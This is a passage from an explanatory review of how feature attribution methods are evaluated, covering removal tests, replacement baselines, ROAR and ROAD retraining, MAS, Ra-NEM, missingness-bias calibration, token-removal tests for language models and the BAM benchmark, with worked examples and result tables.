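High comprehensiveness is good because it means removing the top features lowered the score. Low sufficiency is good because it means the top features alone nearly preserved the score. Despite its name, sufficiency measures how far the top features fall short of being sufficient. Averaging either measure over several values of k makes it less dependent on any one choice.

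Another test removes inputs in ranked order, starting from the top, until the predicted class changes, and records the share removed. A low share is good. People call the removed inputs the "minimal deletion set", although some other set could be smaller.

The table gives all these measures for the fireboat photograph, assuming that every test fills missing quarters with black, that k is 2, and that the label changes when the probability drops below 0.5.

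| Measure | Good value | Correct order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, most relevant first | High | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| AOPC, least relevant first | Low | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Deletion score | Low | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Insertion score | High | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Comprehensiveness | High | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Sufficiency | Low | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Minimal deletion | Low | 50% | 75% |

All the measures agree here because each quarter contributes separately.

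### When two features do the same job

With a zero baseline, the function f = max(a, b) outputs 1 at the point (1, 1), and either input alone is enough to produce that output. If an attribution ranks a first and k is 1, removing a leaves the output at max(0, 1) = 1, so comprehensiveness is 0, the worst possible value. Keeping only a also gives max(1, 0) = 1, so sufficiency is 0, the best possible value. Ranking b first gives the same two results.

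Both results describe the function correctly, since a is enough to produce the output but isn't necessary for it. No ranking of these two inputs can score higher on comprehensiveness, so the low score isn't a fault in the attribution. The opposite happens with the product x1·x2 from the three-feature example, which needs both inputs. With x1 ranked first, comprehensiveness is 6, the best possible value, and sufficiency is also 6, the worst.

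Redundancy like this is common in real inputs. A review may call a film both "wonderful" and "superb". In the earlier photograph with two copies of the same bird, blacking out either half barely lowered the class probability.

Removing more features helps to separate good rankings from bad ones. Suppose the function has a third input, c, which it ignores. The order a, b, c has a deletion score of 0.50 and the order a, c, b has 0.83, so putting the useless input ahead of b worsens the deletion score. The insertion score is 0.83 for both orders, because the output is 1 once a is present. A method can therefore miss every duplicate piece of evidence and still get an excellent insertion score. This could matter to a clinician who wants to see every sign that could support a diagnosis.

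### The same order with different amounts

These tests use the sizes of the attributions only to rank the features. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*, give the example of two attributions for the same three features, (1, 2, 3) and (1, 1.1, 100). The third feature is somewhat more important than the others in the first attribution, but is nearly the whole explanation in the second. Both attributions give the same removal order, so their curves and scores are identical.

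Adding the same constant to every attribution doesn't change their order either, so these tests can't detect it. A correlation over sets of equal size also can't detect it.

### Magnitude Aligned Scoring

Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, proposed a correction called Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS). It runs an ordinary insertion or deletion test and compares two quantities at each step k. Rk is the class probability, rescaled to run between 0 and 1. For insertion, Dk is the share of the total attribution, in absolute value, that belongs to the pixels added so far. For deletion, it is the share that belongs to the pixels still in place. The average gap between R and D serves as a penalty:

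MAS insertion = average of R − average of |R − D|

MAS deletion = average of R + average of |R − D|

High insertion values and low deletion values are still good. With the fireboat photograph and a black starting image, the attributions (4, 3, 1, 1) have no penalty, because their shares of the total match each quarter's share of the probability. Adding 2 to each gives (6, 5, 3, 3), which keeps the order but has a penalty of about 0.07.

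In one example, two methods produce similar maps for a photograph of a warplane. A version of integrated gradients scatters small values over the background. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, gives a sharper map. The ordinary insertion scores were 0.992 for integrated gradients and 0.975 for guided backpropagation. Subtracting their penalties of 0.183 and 0.067 gave MAS scores of 0.809 and 0.908, which reversed the order.

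They then modified attributions for 1,000 images from each of two datasets. Adding a constant of 5% to 50% of the highest attribution changed the MAS scores but none of the older scores. They also measured how consistently each test ranks the same three methods from image to image, using Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 when the order never varies. On ImageNet with a ResNet-101 network, switching from the ordinary tests to MAS raised alpha from 0.479 to 0.634 for insertion and from 0.378 to 0.678 for deletion. On satellite photographs, alpha for insertion rose from 0.015 to only 0.158.

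These results show that MAS responds to the size of attributions and gives steadier rankings, but they don't prove that the rankings are right. Walker and colleagues treat the scattered values on the warplane photograph as noise, which is correct only if the classifier ignored the background. The penalty also assumes that credit should follow the curve step by step, which is a problem when features are redundant. For max(a, b), dividing the credit equally has a penalty of 0.25 in both tests, while giving it all to a has a penalty of 0 in the insertion test and 0.5 in the deletion test. The insertion penalty therefore favors giving all the credit to a, and the deletion penalty favors the equal division. MAS also uses absolute values, so it can't detect an attribution with the wrong sign.

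### Soundness and completeness

Li and colleagues separate two ways for an attribution to go wrong. It can give credit to features that carry no information for the prediction, or it can miss features that do. They define one measure for each:

- **Soundness** is the share of the credit that falls on predictive features.
- **Completeness** is the share of the predictive information that lies in features with credit. This has nothing to do with attributions adding up to the output.

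Nobody knows in advance which features are predictive, so the researchers use the model's accuracy on a set of labelled images as a guide. To estimate soundness, they start with empty images and add features in batches, from highest attribution to lowest. If a batch raises accuracy by less than a chosen minimum, they mark its features as not predictive. They stop when accuracy reaches a set level. Soundness is the total attribution of the unmarked features divided by the total attribution of all the features added.

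One test of completeness removes every feature whose attribution exceeds a threshold and measures the drop in accuracy. A larger drop means that the attribution found more of the predictive information. An ordinary deletion test might remove the top 20% of pixels for every map, but a threshold removes more pixels when a map has many high values than when it has one sharp peak. The maps have to share a scale, since multiplying one of them by 10 would push more of its pixels over the threshold.

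Li and colleagues first tested the measures on a model whose correct attributions they knew, one that adds up 200 random numbers and outputs the sign of the total. Taking credit away from predictive features lowered completeness and left soundness at 1. Giving credit to useless features lowered soundness.

They then altered the maps that three attribution methods produced for a VGG16 network, changing the values a lot but the order of the inputs very little. For each test, they measured the distance between the two closest curves among the original and altered maps. This distance was 0.503 for completeness, 0.183 for soundness and 0.019 for deletion, where the curves nearly overlapped. Some of this difference comes from the design of the completeness test, which uses the attribution values as thresholds.

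Measuring soundness and completeness can show what kind of improvement a method offers. When the researchers averaged integrated gradients over noisy copies of each image, soundness clearly improved, but completeness improved for only one of three versions. The deletion test did not clearly show the benefit. The researchers recommend methods with high completeness for clinical medicine, where missing a relevant feature is a serious error, and methods with high soundness where wrongly marking a feature as relevant does more harm.

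Redundancy remains a problem for soundness. If the procedure has already added one of two duplicate features, adding the other won't raise the accuracy, so the procedure marks it as not predictive. When features work only in combination, the procedure instead misses the first one added, because it has no effect alone. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a feature's contribution depends on which others are present, and add features in batches to reduce the bias.

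### Training a method to pass the test

Walker, Jha and Ewetz (2025), in *Metric-Driven Attributions for Vision Transformers*, ask why researchers who judge attributions by these metrics don't use the metrics to generate the attributions. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, do so for insertion and deletion. Their method, Ra-NEM, trains a second network to rank the pixels of an image while the classifier stays fixed. Each training step works as follows:

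1. The second network reads the classifier's internal activations and gives every pixel an attribution.
2. The software adds random noise to the attributions, sorts the pixels, and keeps the top k, where k is a random number.
3. It replaces the other pixels with black, a blurred copy or random noise.
4. The classifier processes the result. Training adjusts the second network to raise the probability of the class that the classifier predicted for the original image.

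Because k is random, this estimates the area under the insertion curve, which is the average probability over all values of k. Sorting has no useful gradient for training, so the software uses a smooth approximation when computing gradients.

Møller and colleagues trained the method on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested it on 1,000 others. The table shows the insertion score minus the deletion score for four classifiers. Higher values are better. NEMt is an earlier method with the same kind of second network, and IBA searches for a mask that keeps only the information the classifier needs.

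| Method | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | VGG16 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.468 | 0.395 | 0.506 |
| NEMt | 0.505 | 0.440 | 0.304 | 0.443 |
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.253 | 0.532 | 0.336 |
| IBA | 0.531 | 0.311 | 0.522 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 0.397 | 0.332 | 0.313 | 0.456 |
| Plain gradient | 0.396 | 0.158 | 0.296 | 0.325 |

Ra-NEM had the best score on three classifiers and came fifth of nine methods on VGG16. Its average score was 0.494, compared with 0.423 for NEMt and 0.422 for RISE. On the three classifiers where IBA ran, IBA averaged 0.455 and Ra-NEM averaged 0.490. Ra-NEM took 12 to 16 minutes to train for each classifier, and then about 0.004 seconds per image, compared with nearly 13 seconds for RISE. The researchers think it did worse on VGG16 because it predicts a ranking in one pass, while most of the other methods work directly with the classifier's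 output for each new image.

They argue that anyone who accepts these curves as a measure of faithfulness should welcome a method that optimises them. They also have evidence that Ra-NEM didn't simply learn the details of the test. Its training used random values of k and three kinds of replacement. When they trained it for ConvNeXt with only random noise as the replacement, it scored 0.465, almost the same as the 0.468 from training with all three, even though the test used black and blur.

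Ra-NEM also did well on other tests. On ResNet-50, removing the 16.8% of the image that it ranked highest changed the predicted class, compared with 24.2% for RISE and 31.3% for integrated gradients. When the researchers added small amounts of noise to the images, Ra-NEM's attributions changed less on average than those of the other methods. Its attributions changed greatly when the researchers randomised the classifier's weights.

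A high score on a method's own training objective may be weak evidence that the method explains the model. Testing on new photographs shows that Ra-NEM didn't memorise its training images, but the criterion was the same in training and testing. Infidelity had the same problem, because each choice of perturbations has its own optimal attribution. The minimal deletion test isn't independent of Ra-NEM's training criterion either, since it blacks out pixels in the same order. The other two tests are more independent, but they don't check whether the ranking is correct. A map that never changed would be perfectly stable under noise, and a map that depended arbitrarily on the weights would change when they did.

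A fitted ranking is useful to someone who wants a small set of pixels that preserves the prediction. But it gives only an order, and Møller and colleagues note that its values don't show how much the output would fall. They prove that the order with the best insertion score identifies the best set of every size, provided that each best set contains the next smaller one. They concede that this condition is unrealistic for many models.

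When the condition fails, the best single input to keep may not belong to the best pair. An example is f(a, b, c) = max(0.6c, a·b) at (1, 1, 1), with a zero baseline. The output is 1 and comes from a·b. The best single input to keep is c, which gives 0.6, but the best pair is a and b, which gives 1.

| Order | Insertion | Deletion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, a, b | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| a, c, b | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0 |
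| a, b, c | 0.50 | 0.57 | −0.07 |

Swapping a and b doesn't affect the scores, so these rows cover every possible order. A method that optimised the difference perfectly would rank c first, although removing c from this input leaves the output at 1.

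## How much does the score depend on how a feature is removed?

A removal test has to replace the removed feature with something, and the altered input may be unlike anything the model saw in training. If blacking out 30% of a photograph's pixels lowers the model's predicted probability of "fireboat", the drop alone doesn't show whether those pixels mattered or the model responds erratically to black specks.

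Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this confusion can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The surviving pixels still held most of the information needed to classify the photographs, and the original network failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

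Tabular data has the same problem. Replacing a wealthy applicant's income with the average leaves a person with an ordinary income and an enormous tax bill. Sarpong and Commey describe an alternative, averaging the model's output over cases that share the values of the features still known. This gives the same results as replacement only when the features are independent. If the model is f(x1, x2) = x1, and x1 and x2 are both 0 for half the population and both 1 for the rest, replacing x1 with its average at (1, 1) lowers the output by ½. Averaging over people with x2 = 1 doesn't lower it, because they all have x1 = 1 too. The alternative avoids impossible inputs, but here it shows no effect from removing the only feature the model uses. Most of the remedies below involve the same trade-off between keeping inputs realistic and removing the feature's information.

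### Why no replacement is neutral

In a linear model, swapping a feature's value xi for a replacement ri lowers the output by wi(xi − ri), where wi is the feature's slope. The best deletion order starts with the feature that causes the largest drop, so the best ranking depends on the choice of replacement. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) proves this for two kinds of replacement.

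The investment model from the first section, C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, shows how the way a feature is removed affects the score. The investor holds $100,000 in the first investment (x1) and $1,000 in the second (x2).

| Replacement | Drop from x1 | Drop from x2 | Best to remove first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 105,000 | 10,000 | x1 |
| $1,000 less than the current value | 1,050 | 10,000 | x2 |
| Averages of $98,000 and $500 | 2,100 | 5,000 | x2 |

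On a linear model, replacing a feature with zero lowers the output by gradient times input. Integrated gradients and occlusion with a zero baseline give the same numbers, so all three methods get the best possible deletion score. Lowering every feature by the same amount makes the drops proportional to the gradient, so the plain gradient scores best. When the test replaces features with their averages, integrated gradients with those averages as the baseline scores best. A method therefore has an advantage in any test that uses the same baseline.

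In their second proof, Picard and colleagues add random noise between 0 and 1 to each removed feature and conclude that the plain gradient gives the best order. That conclusion is incorrect because such noise raises a feature by ½ on average, which increases the output when the slopes are positive, so the reverse order then has the lowest deletion score. The plain gradient gives the best order if the noise lowers every feature equally. In both cases the best order depends only on the slopes, so the error doesn't affect their main point.

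Neither ranking in the table is wrong. Setting the investments to zero tests their contributions, while lowering each by $1,000 tests the slopes.

### Eleven ways to remove a pixel

For a deep network, nobody can work out the best order from a formula, so Picard and colleagues ran the tests. They used a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, more than 15 attribution methods, over 2,000 images and 11 replacement schemes:

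- **Single colours:** zero, a random colour, the dataset's average or median colour, or the average colour of the image itself
- **Noise:** random values from a uniform or a normal distribution
- **Shuffling:** moving the removed pixels around the whole image or within a small area
- **Frequencies:** scrambling either the strength or the position of the wave patterns that make up the image

The methods' ranking by deletion score changed sharply with the removal scheme, so a researcher could make a favoured method look good by choosing the right scheme.

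Insertion rankings were much steadier across 14,000 explanations, but Picard and colleagues trust them less. They measured how unfamiliar each altered image was to the network by comparing the network's internal activations for that image with those for the closest training image. Strongly out-of-distribution images accounted for 80% of the insertion score, whereas 80% of the deletion score came from images still fairly close to the training data. Insertion starts with only replacement pixels, so it favours maps that quickly make the image look familiar again. The rankings may be steady because this advantage is similar under every replacement scheme.

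The 80% figures show where the area under each curve builds up, which isn't necessarily where the methods differ. Every deletion curve starts from the same original photograph, so all methods share much of the early area. The ranking could still depend on the later, stranger images.

Deletion was as unstable on a vision transformer as on the ResNet50, while insertion was somewhat less stable on the transformer. The transformer test used nine schemes and 6,000 explanations.

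An ideal replacement would remove information without making the image unfamiliar. Picard and colleagues measured how much information was removed by using the network's logits, since lower logits mean that less evidence for any class remains. None of the existing schemes did well on both criteria. The more information a scheme removed, the more unfamiliar its images became. Many replacements also supplied evidence for a class themselves, since the network confidently assigned a class to most images that contained only the replacement.

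Generative models can replace a removed feature with realistic content, but that content may contain the same evidence. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct attribution ranks the snow first, so the test removes it, but the generator fills the gap with more snow. The classifier still predicts a husky, and the correct attribution gets a bad score. Picard and colleagues also show two very different masks for one photograph, one of them random. The reconstructions are so similar that the two masks would get similar deletion scores.

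### A replacement made for one model

They propose building a separate replacement image for each network. The image should produce zero activations in the layer just before the output, so that the final logits come only from that layer's fixed biases. To keep the image fairly natural, the software gives its wave patterns the average strengths found in the dataset. It then adjusts their positions, φ, to minimise

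‖h(image(φ))‖²

where h is the list of activations entering the final layer. On the ResNet50, the resulting image gave a better trade-off than the existing schemes, removing more information while staying closer to the training data.

This replacement looks very different from one network to the next, so it can't serve as a common standard for comparing them. The optimisation may also miss the best image. The whole image produces almost no activation, but a patch of it pasted into a photograph may still create edges that the network responds to. A better trade-off also doesn't prove that the resulting rankings of attribution methods are correct.

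### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues tried to make the altered images familiar by training on them. Their test, called ROAR (remove and retrain), works as follows:

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10% of the pixels in each image with the average colour. Make further copies of the dataset with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. Train a new network from scratch on each altered training set, and measure its accuracy on test images altered in the same way. Repeat this five times.

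A larger fall in accuracy means a better attribution, because the removed pixels held information that the new network couldn't get elsewhere.

The researchers tested 18 versions of attribution methods on photographs of everyday objects, birds and food. The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than a random order at every level of removal on all three datasets. They had appeared to work when the network was not retrained. A simple edge detector, which ignores the network, did as well as these methods or better.

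SmoothGrad also did no better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the attributions before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, both did far better. Squaring without averaging only slightly beat the random order. Hooker and colleagues did not establish why the two methods succeeded, but noticed that they tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels.

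The main objection to ROAR is that it tests a retrained model instead of the original. Suppose a lender's model uses only income, but the tax column contains the same information. If a tester removes income and retrains, the new model will use tax and lose no accuracy. Income then appears unimportant, although the original model used nothing else. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of model and the problem of duplicate inputs, but argue that a fall in accuracy is still good evidence that the removed inputs informed the original model. For duplicates, they recommend testing many levels of removal and looking for a sharp fall in accuracy when the last copy is removed.

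The ROAR paper's own demonstration illustrates the objection. It used generated data with 16 features, of which four carried information about the label, and a supposedly worst possible ranking that put the other 12 first. Without retraining, accuracy fell as soon as features were removed in this order. With retraining, accuracy held until the informative four were removed. The paper presents this as a success for ROAR. But all 16 features also contained a shared source of noise, and the original least-squares model used the 12 to subtract that noise from the other four. The retrained model did not need the 12 because it could cancel most of the noise using the informative four alone. ROAR correctly identified which features carried information about the label, but not which ones the original model relied on.

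### When the shape of the gap reveals the label

Retraining has another flaw, which is that the new network can learn from the pattern of missing pixels. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) give an example in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. A classifier decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution ranks the object's pixels first, so the test covers the object with a grey patch. The retrained network can read the answer from the patch's position, so its accuracy stays high and the good attribution gets a poor score.

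They describe the leak with mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. Let C be the class, M the mask that marks the removed pixels, and x′ the altered image. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is the information available to the retrained network. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape. The third is the information the mask would add for someone who had already seen the altered image.

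In the left-or-right example, the class carries one bit of information, and the remaining pixels reveal nothing about it. With a visible grey patch, the terms are 0 + 1 − 0, so the network gets the full bit. If the fill blended in perfectly, the image would not reveal the mask, so the terms would be 0 + 1 − 1 and accuracy would correctly fall to chance.

The leak can be very large. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, with no pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from a smoothed version of integrated gradients, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. Another small network could detect almost without error which pixels had been filled with the average colour.

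Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four that share a side with it each have a weight of 1/6, and the four on the diagonals each have a weight of 1/12. Some neighbours may be missing too, so the software solves the equations for all missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't recognise the averaged pixels.

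Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods under different versions of the test. The table shows the Spearman correlations between these rankings.

| Rankings compared | Average colour | Neighbour averages with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Most and least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most and least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
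| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Retraining hardly changed the rankings once the fill was less conspicuous, so ROAD leaves it out. ROAD therefore tests the original model, and evaluating one attribution method took 33 seconds, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR.

The higher correlations show that the tests agree more, but a common bias could explain the agreement. Neighbouring pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, so averaging the neighbours of a single missing pixel can nearly restore it. Removing scattered pixels therefore destroys little information, even if the model relied on them, while removing a compact region destroys much more.

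Two papers report evidence of such a bias. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) describes a ROAR experiment on CIFAR-10 in which, for pixels selected with integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of them were removed. Grad-CAM, which produces smooth maps, scored slightly better than the paper's own method, but smoothing that method's maps closed the gap. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds a persistent bias toward blurry maps in both ROAR and ROAD. When blurring a finished map improves its score, the improvement can't come from new information about the model, because blurring adds none.

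*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) also avoids retraining. It regenerates the input without the removed content, and uses the same number of random deletions as a control for leakage. The control shows whether it matters which content is removed, and not only how much. Regeneration can still restore evidence, as in the husky example.

### Subtracting deletion from insertion

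Another response is to subtract one score from another and hope that the effect of unfamiliar images cancels. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2023), in *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, object to ROAR because an attribution should explain the given model, and retraining changes it. They propose DiffID, the difference between insertion and deletion. For a fraction δ of the pixels, it is

f(x without the least important δ) − f(x without the most important δ)

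The paper describes removing the least important pixels in both terms, which is a mistake because the difference would then be zero. Both images have the same number of pixels replaced, and these are filled with an average colour, which creates softer edges than black.

Suppose a photograph scores 0.9. Losing the information in the least important 30% of its pixels lowers the score by 0.05, and losing the information in the most important 30% lowers it by 0.5. If the strangeness of the altered images lowers both scores by another 0.2, they become 0.65 and 0.2. Their difference is 0.45, the same as it would be without the extra drop. But if the least important pixels are scattered and removing them causes an extra drop of 0.1, while the most important form a block and removing them causes an extra drop of 0.3, the difference becomes 0.65. The extra drops cancel only when they are equal, and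 Yang and colleagues accept that DiffID doesn't fully remove the problem.

Taking the difference between the insertion and deletion scores gives the scale a natural zero. In tests on 50,000 ImageNet photographs with a VGG-16 network, a random ranking scored 0.227 on both, so its difference is 0.

The result can also depend on which of the two tests separates the methods more. On ResNet-34, Yang and colleagues' attribution method scored 0.547 on insertion and 0.257 on deletion. The plain gradient did worse on insertion, at 0.487, but much better on deletion, at 0.175. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score puts the gradient ahead, 0.312 to 0.290, although Yang and colleagues write that their method consistently outperformed the others.

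Picard and colleagues tested whether subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score makes rankings less dependent on the replacement. Earlier researchers had reported that it did, using a measure called symmetric relevance gain, which does the same subtraction. With ten replacement schemes and 12 attribution methods, Picard and colleagues found that measure as unstable as the two original scores. They think the earlier results looked stable because the replacements removed little information. Møller and colleagues used two kinds of replacement because they knew the scores were sensitive to this choice. This shows some of the variation but doesn't establish which replacement is right.

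### Correcting the model's outputs

Unfamiliar inputs may push a model's predictions towards one class, an effect known as missingness bias. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly labels "tumour". Covering irrelevant parts of the scan changes the label to "healthy", even though the tumour is still visible. An attribution method that learns from such outputs will credit the irrelevant parts.

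To measure the bias, they compare how often the model predicts each class on altered and on clean inputs:

bias = Σc qc · ln(qc / pc)

Here pc is the share of clean inputs that the model assigns to class c, and qc is the same share for altered inputs. Suppose the model labels 50% of the clean scans "tumour" but 10% of the altered ones. The bias is then 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.37. A value of 0 means that the overall shares are unchanged, but individual predictions may still differ, since changes in opposite directions can cancel.

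Their correction, MCal, adjusts the model's logits z with a linear formula, Wz + b, without changing the model itself. Training chooses W and b so that the adjusted output on an altered input matches the model's prediction on the clean one. For a two-class model, W and b contain only six numbers in total, and training can't get stuck in a false optimum. The bias caused by removing features depends on how much is removed, so the researchers recommend a separate correction for each level of removal.

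Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on eight medical datasets: three of images, two of exam questions and three of patient records. The models were a vision transformer, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and XGBoost, a program that builds decision trees. MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining the model or changing its architecture, and it didn't harm accuracy on clean inputs. XGBoost's built-in handling of missing values made the bias worse on two of the three patient-record datasets. They conclude that missingness bias is often a superficial effect in the outputs, which can be corrected without compute-intensive changes to the model.

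The evidence that MCal improves explanations is weaker. On the brain scans, LIME and SHAP got better (lower) sufficiency scores with the corrected model. But MCal trains the model to keep its original prediction when features are missing, so sufficiency could improve even if the ranking of the features didn't. The training target also stays "tumour" even when the altered scan no longer shows the tumour, so the correction may hide some real losses of information along with the false ones.

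MCal needs access to the model's logits, which some commercial services don't provide. It can also overfit when there are many classes and few examples. Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that some models may have a bias that no linear correction can remove.

### Removing words from a language model

Testers can remove a word from a text in several ways. Deleting it shifts every later word to a new position. Replacing it with a placeholder keeps the positions but adds an odd string, such as the "UNKWORDS" that Sridhar and colleagues used. A language model first converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding, so testers can also remove a word by setting its embeddings to zero.

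*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) uses the third option. Decoder-only models, which include most chatbots, write text one token at a time by assigning a probability to every possible next token. The paper builds on two earlier "soft" tests, which remove tokens at random instead of cutting the list at a fixed rank. With attributions scaled to between 0 and 1, a token with an attribution of 0.8 has an 80% chance of keeping its embedding in the sufficiency test and an 80% chance of losing it in the comprehensiveness test.

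Both tests measure how far the next-token probabilities move from those for the original text. They use the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 for probabilities with no overlap. If D0 is the distance after zeroing every token, the scores are

soft sufficiency = max(0, D0 − Dkept) / D0

soft comprehensiveness = Dremoved / D0

High values are good in both cases, unlike the ordinary sufficiency score, where low is good.

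A method with larger attributions keeps more tokens, so it may score higher on sufficiency even if it ranks them no better. For example, attributions of (0.9, 0.5, 0.1) and (0.81, 0.25, 0.01) rank three words identically, but the first set keeps 1.5 words on average and the second keeps 1.07.

Huang and Chan correct this by raising all of a method's attributions to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same average share of the text. Squaring the first set above gives the second. They repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95%, with 15 random draws each, and compute the area under the resulting curve.

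The correction changed the rankings considerably. The table shows soft sufficiency on IMDb film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Attention uses the weights that the model's last layer gives to earlier tokens. Value zeroing measures the effect of blanking each token inside the network. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients with attention. The two score columns have different scales, so only the ranks are comparable.

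| Method | Words kept before correction | Original score (rank) | Corrected score (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 (1) | 0.590 (3) |
| Random numbers | 80 | 0.132 (2) | 0.551 (8) |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 (3) | 0.585 (4) |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 (4=) | 0.574 (5) |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 (4=) | 0.568 (7) |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 (6) | 0.570 (6) |
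| Attention | 17 | 0.052 (7) | 0.603 (1) |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 (8) | 0.592 (2) |

Random numbers fell from second place to last, and the two lowest-ranked methods moved to the top. Methods had scored well on the original test mostly because they kept more words.

Huang and Chan ran the corrected tests on Llama and Mistral-7B-Instruct, using five datasets. Three are for classification: film reviews, single sentences from reviews (SST2), and yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ). In the other two, the model answers questions about stories or continues biographies. No method was clearly best on sufficiency. Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, with 0.919 against DeepLIFT's 0.887 on Llama and 0.520 against 0.517 on Mistral.

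Grad-ELLM's lead is fragile. For each dataset and model, Huang and Chan chose how many layers it uses according to its score on these same tests. On Llama, the lead also comes entirely from BoolQ, where Grad-ELLM scored 2.398. Over the other four datasets it averages 0.55, behind value zeroing and attention at 0.57.

The BoolQ scores also suggest that the altered inputs are a problem. A comprehensiveness score above 1 means that removing some of the words changed the output more than removing all of them. Every method exceeded 1.5 on BoolQ with Llama, and random numbers reached 1.888. On SST2 with Mistral, random numbers had the highest comprehensiveness. Across the experiments, the methods generally beat random numbers only when the test selected more than half of the text. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the model needs that much context or the methods rank the most important words wrongly.

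The result also depends on whether the model can recalculate its attention after the removal. Normally it does, so losing one word changes how it uses the others. In a second version of the test, Huang and Chan froze the attention at its values for the original text. Value zeroing then had the best average comprehensiveness on Llama, and Grad-ELLM fell from first to seventh of nine methods. Huang and Chan note that even when an equal share of words is kept, a text with zeroed embeddings may still be unlike any the model normally processes.

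## Do methods find the right inputs when the answer is known?

Removal tests alter the input, and this can itself change the score. Experimenters can avoid this by deciding beforehand which features a model will need. For a Boolean classifier with four inputs, they can work out the relevant features exactly. A network that processes photographs has too many inputs for that, so experimenters control its training data instead.

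Researchers who control the training data can usually work out which inputs should matter more, but not by how much. Suppose someone pastes a dog into every training photograph for a classifier that names scenes. The dog appears in bedrooms as often as in cornfields, so it can't help to tell them apart. The trained network may still respond to the dog, for instance with lower confidence, so the dog's correct attribution isn't necessarily zero. But the dog should matter less than the scenery it covers, and less than it would to a classifier trained to name the animal.

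### How BAM plants an order of importance

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built the BAM benchmark on such comparisons. They cut out objects from ten classes, such as birds, dogs and backpacks, and pasted them at random positions into scenes from ten classes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Every object class appears in every scene class, with 1,000 images for each pair and 100,000 in total. They left out scenes that already contained one of the objects.

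Each image has an object label and a scene label, so the same images can train two classifiers. Yang and Kim trained a ResNet50 network on each set of labels, then checked whether the object classifier relied on the objects and the scene classifier on the scenes. When they removed the objects, the object classifier's accuracy fell to chance and the scene classifier's didn't fall. When they replaced the scenes with grey, the scene classifier's accuracy fell to chance and the object classifier's didn't fall.

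The scene classifier was slightly more accurate without the objects. Removing the object raised its confidence for 86.7% of the images it classified correctly and left its confidence about the same for the rest. This supports the assumption that the objects matter less than the scenery behind them.

Yang and Kim also created finer differences in the dog's importance. They trained ten scene classifiers on images in which a dog appeared in one scene class, in two, and so on up to all ten. A dog that appears only in bamboo forests is a good clue to the scene, but it becomes less useful as dogs appear in more classes, and useless once they appear in all ten. As expected, removing the dog from pictures of bamboo forests generally reduced accuracy less when dogs appeared in more classes.

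### BAM's three scores

All three scores use g, the average attribution of the pixels in a region. Yang and Kim first drop negative attributions and rescale each map to run from 0 to 1.

The model contrast score compares two models on the same images. If G is the average of g over correctly classified images, with the pasted object as the region, then

model contrast = G(object classifier) − G(scene classifier)

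If the objects get an average credit of 0.60 for the object classifier and 0.25 for the scene classifier, the score is 0.35. Higher scores are better. Because the score is a difference, a blank map can't do well merely by giving the useless object no credit.

The input dependence rate compares two images on the scene classifier:

input dependence = share of images where g(with object) < g(without object)

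Suppose the object's region gets 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1 in four images, and the original scenery in the same places gets 0.4, 0.35, 0.3 and 0.2. The object gets less credit than the scenery in three of the four images, so the rate is 75%. Randomly chosen regions score about 50%.

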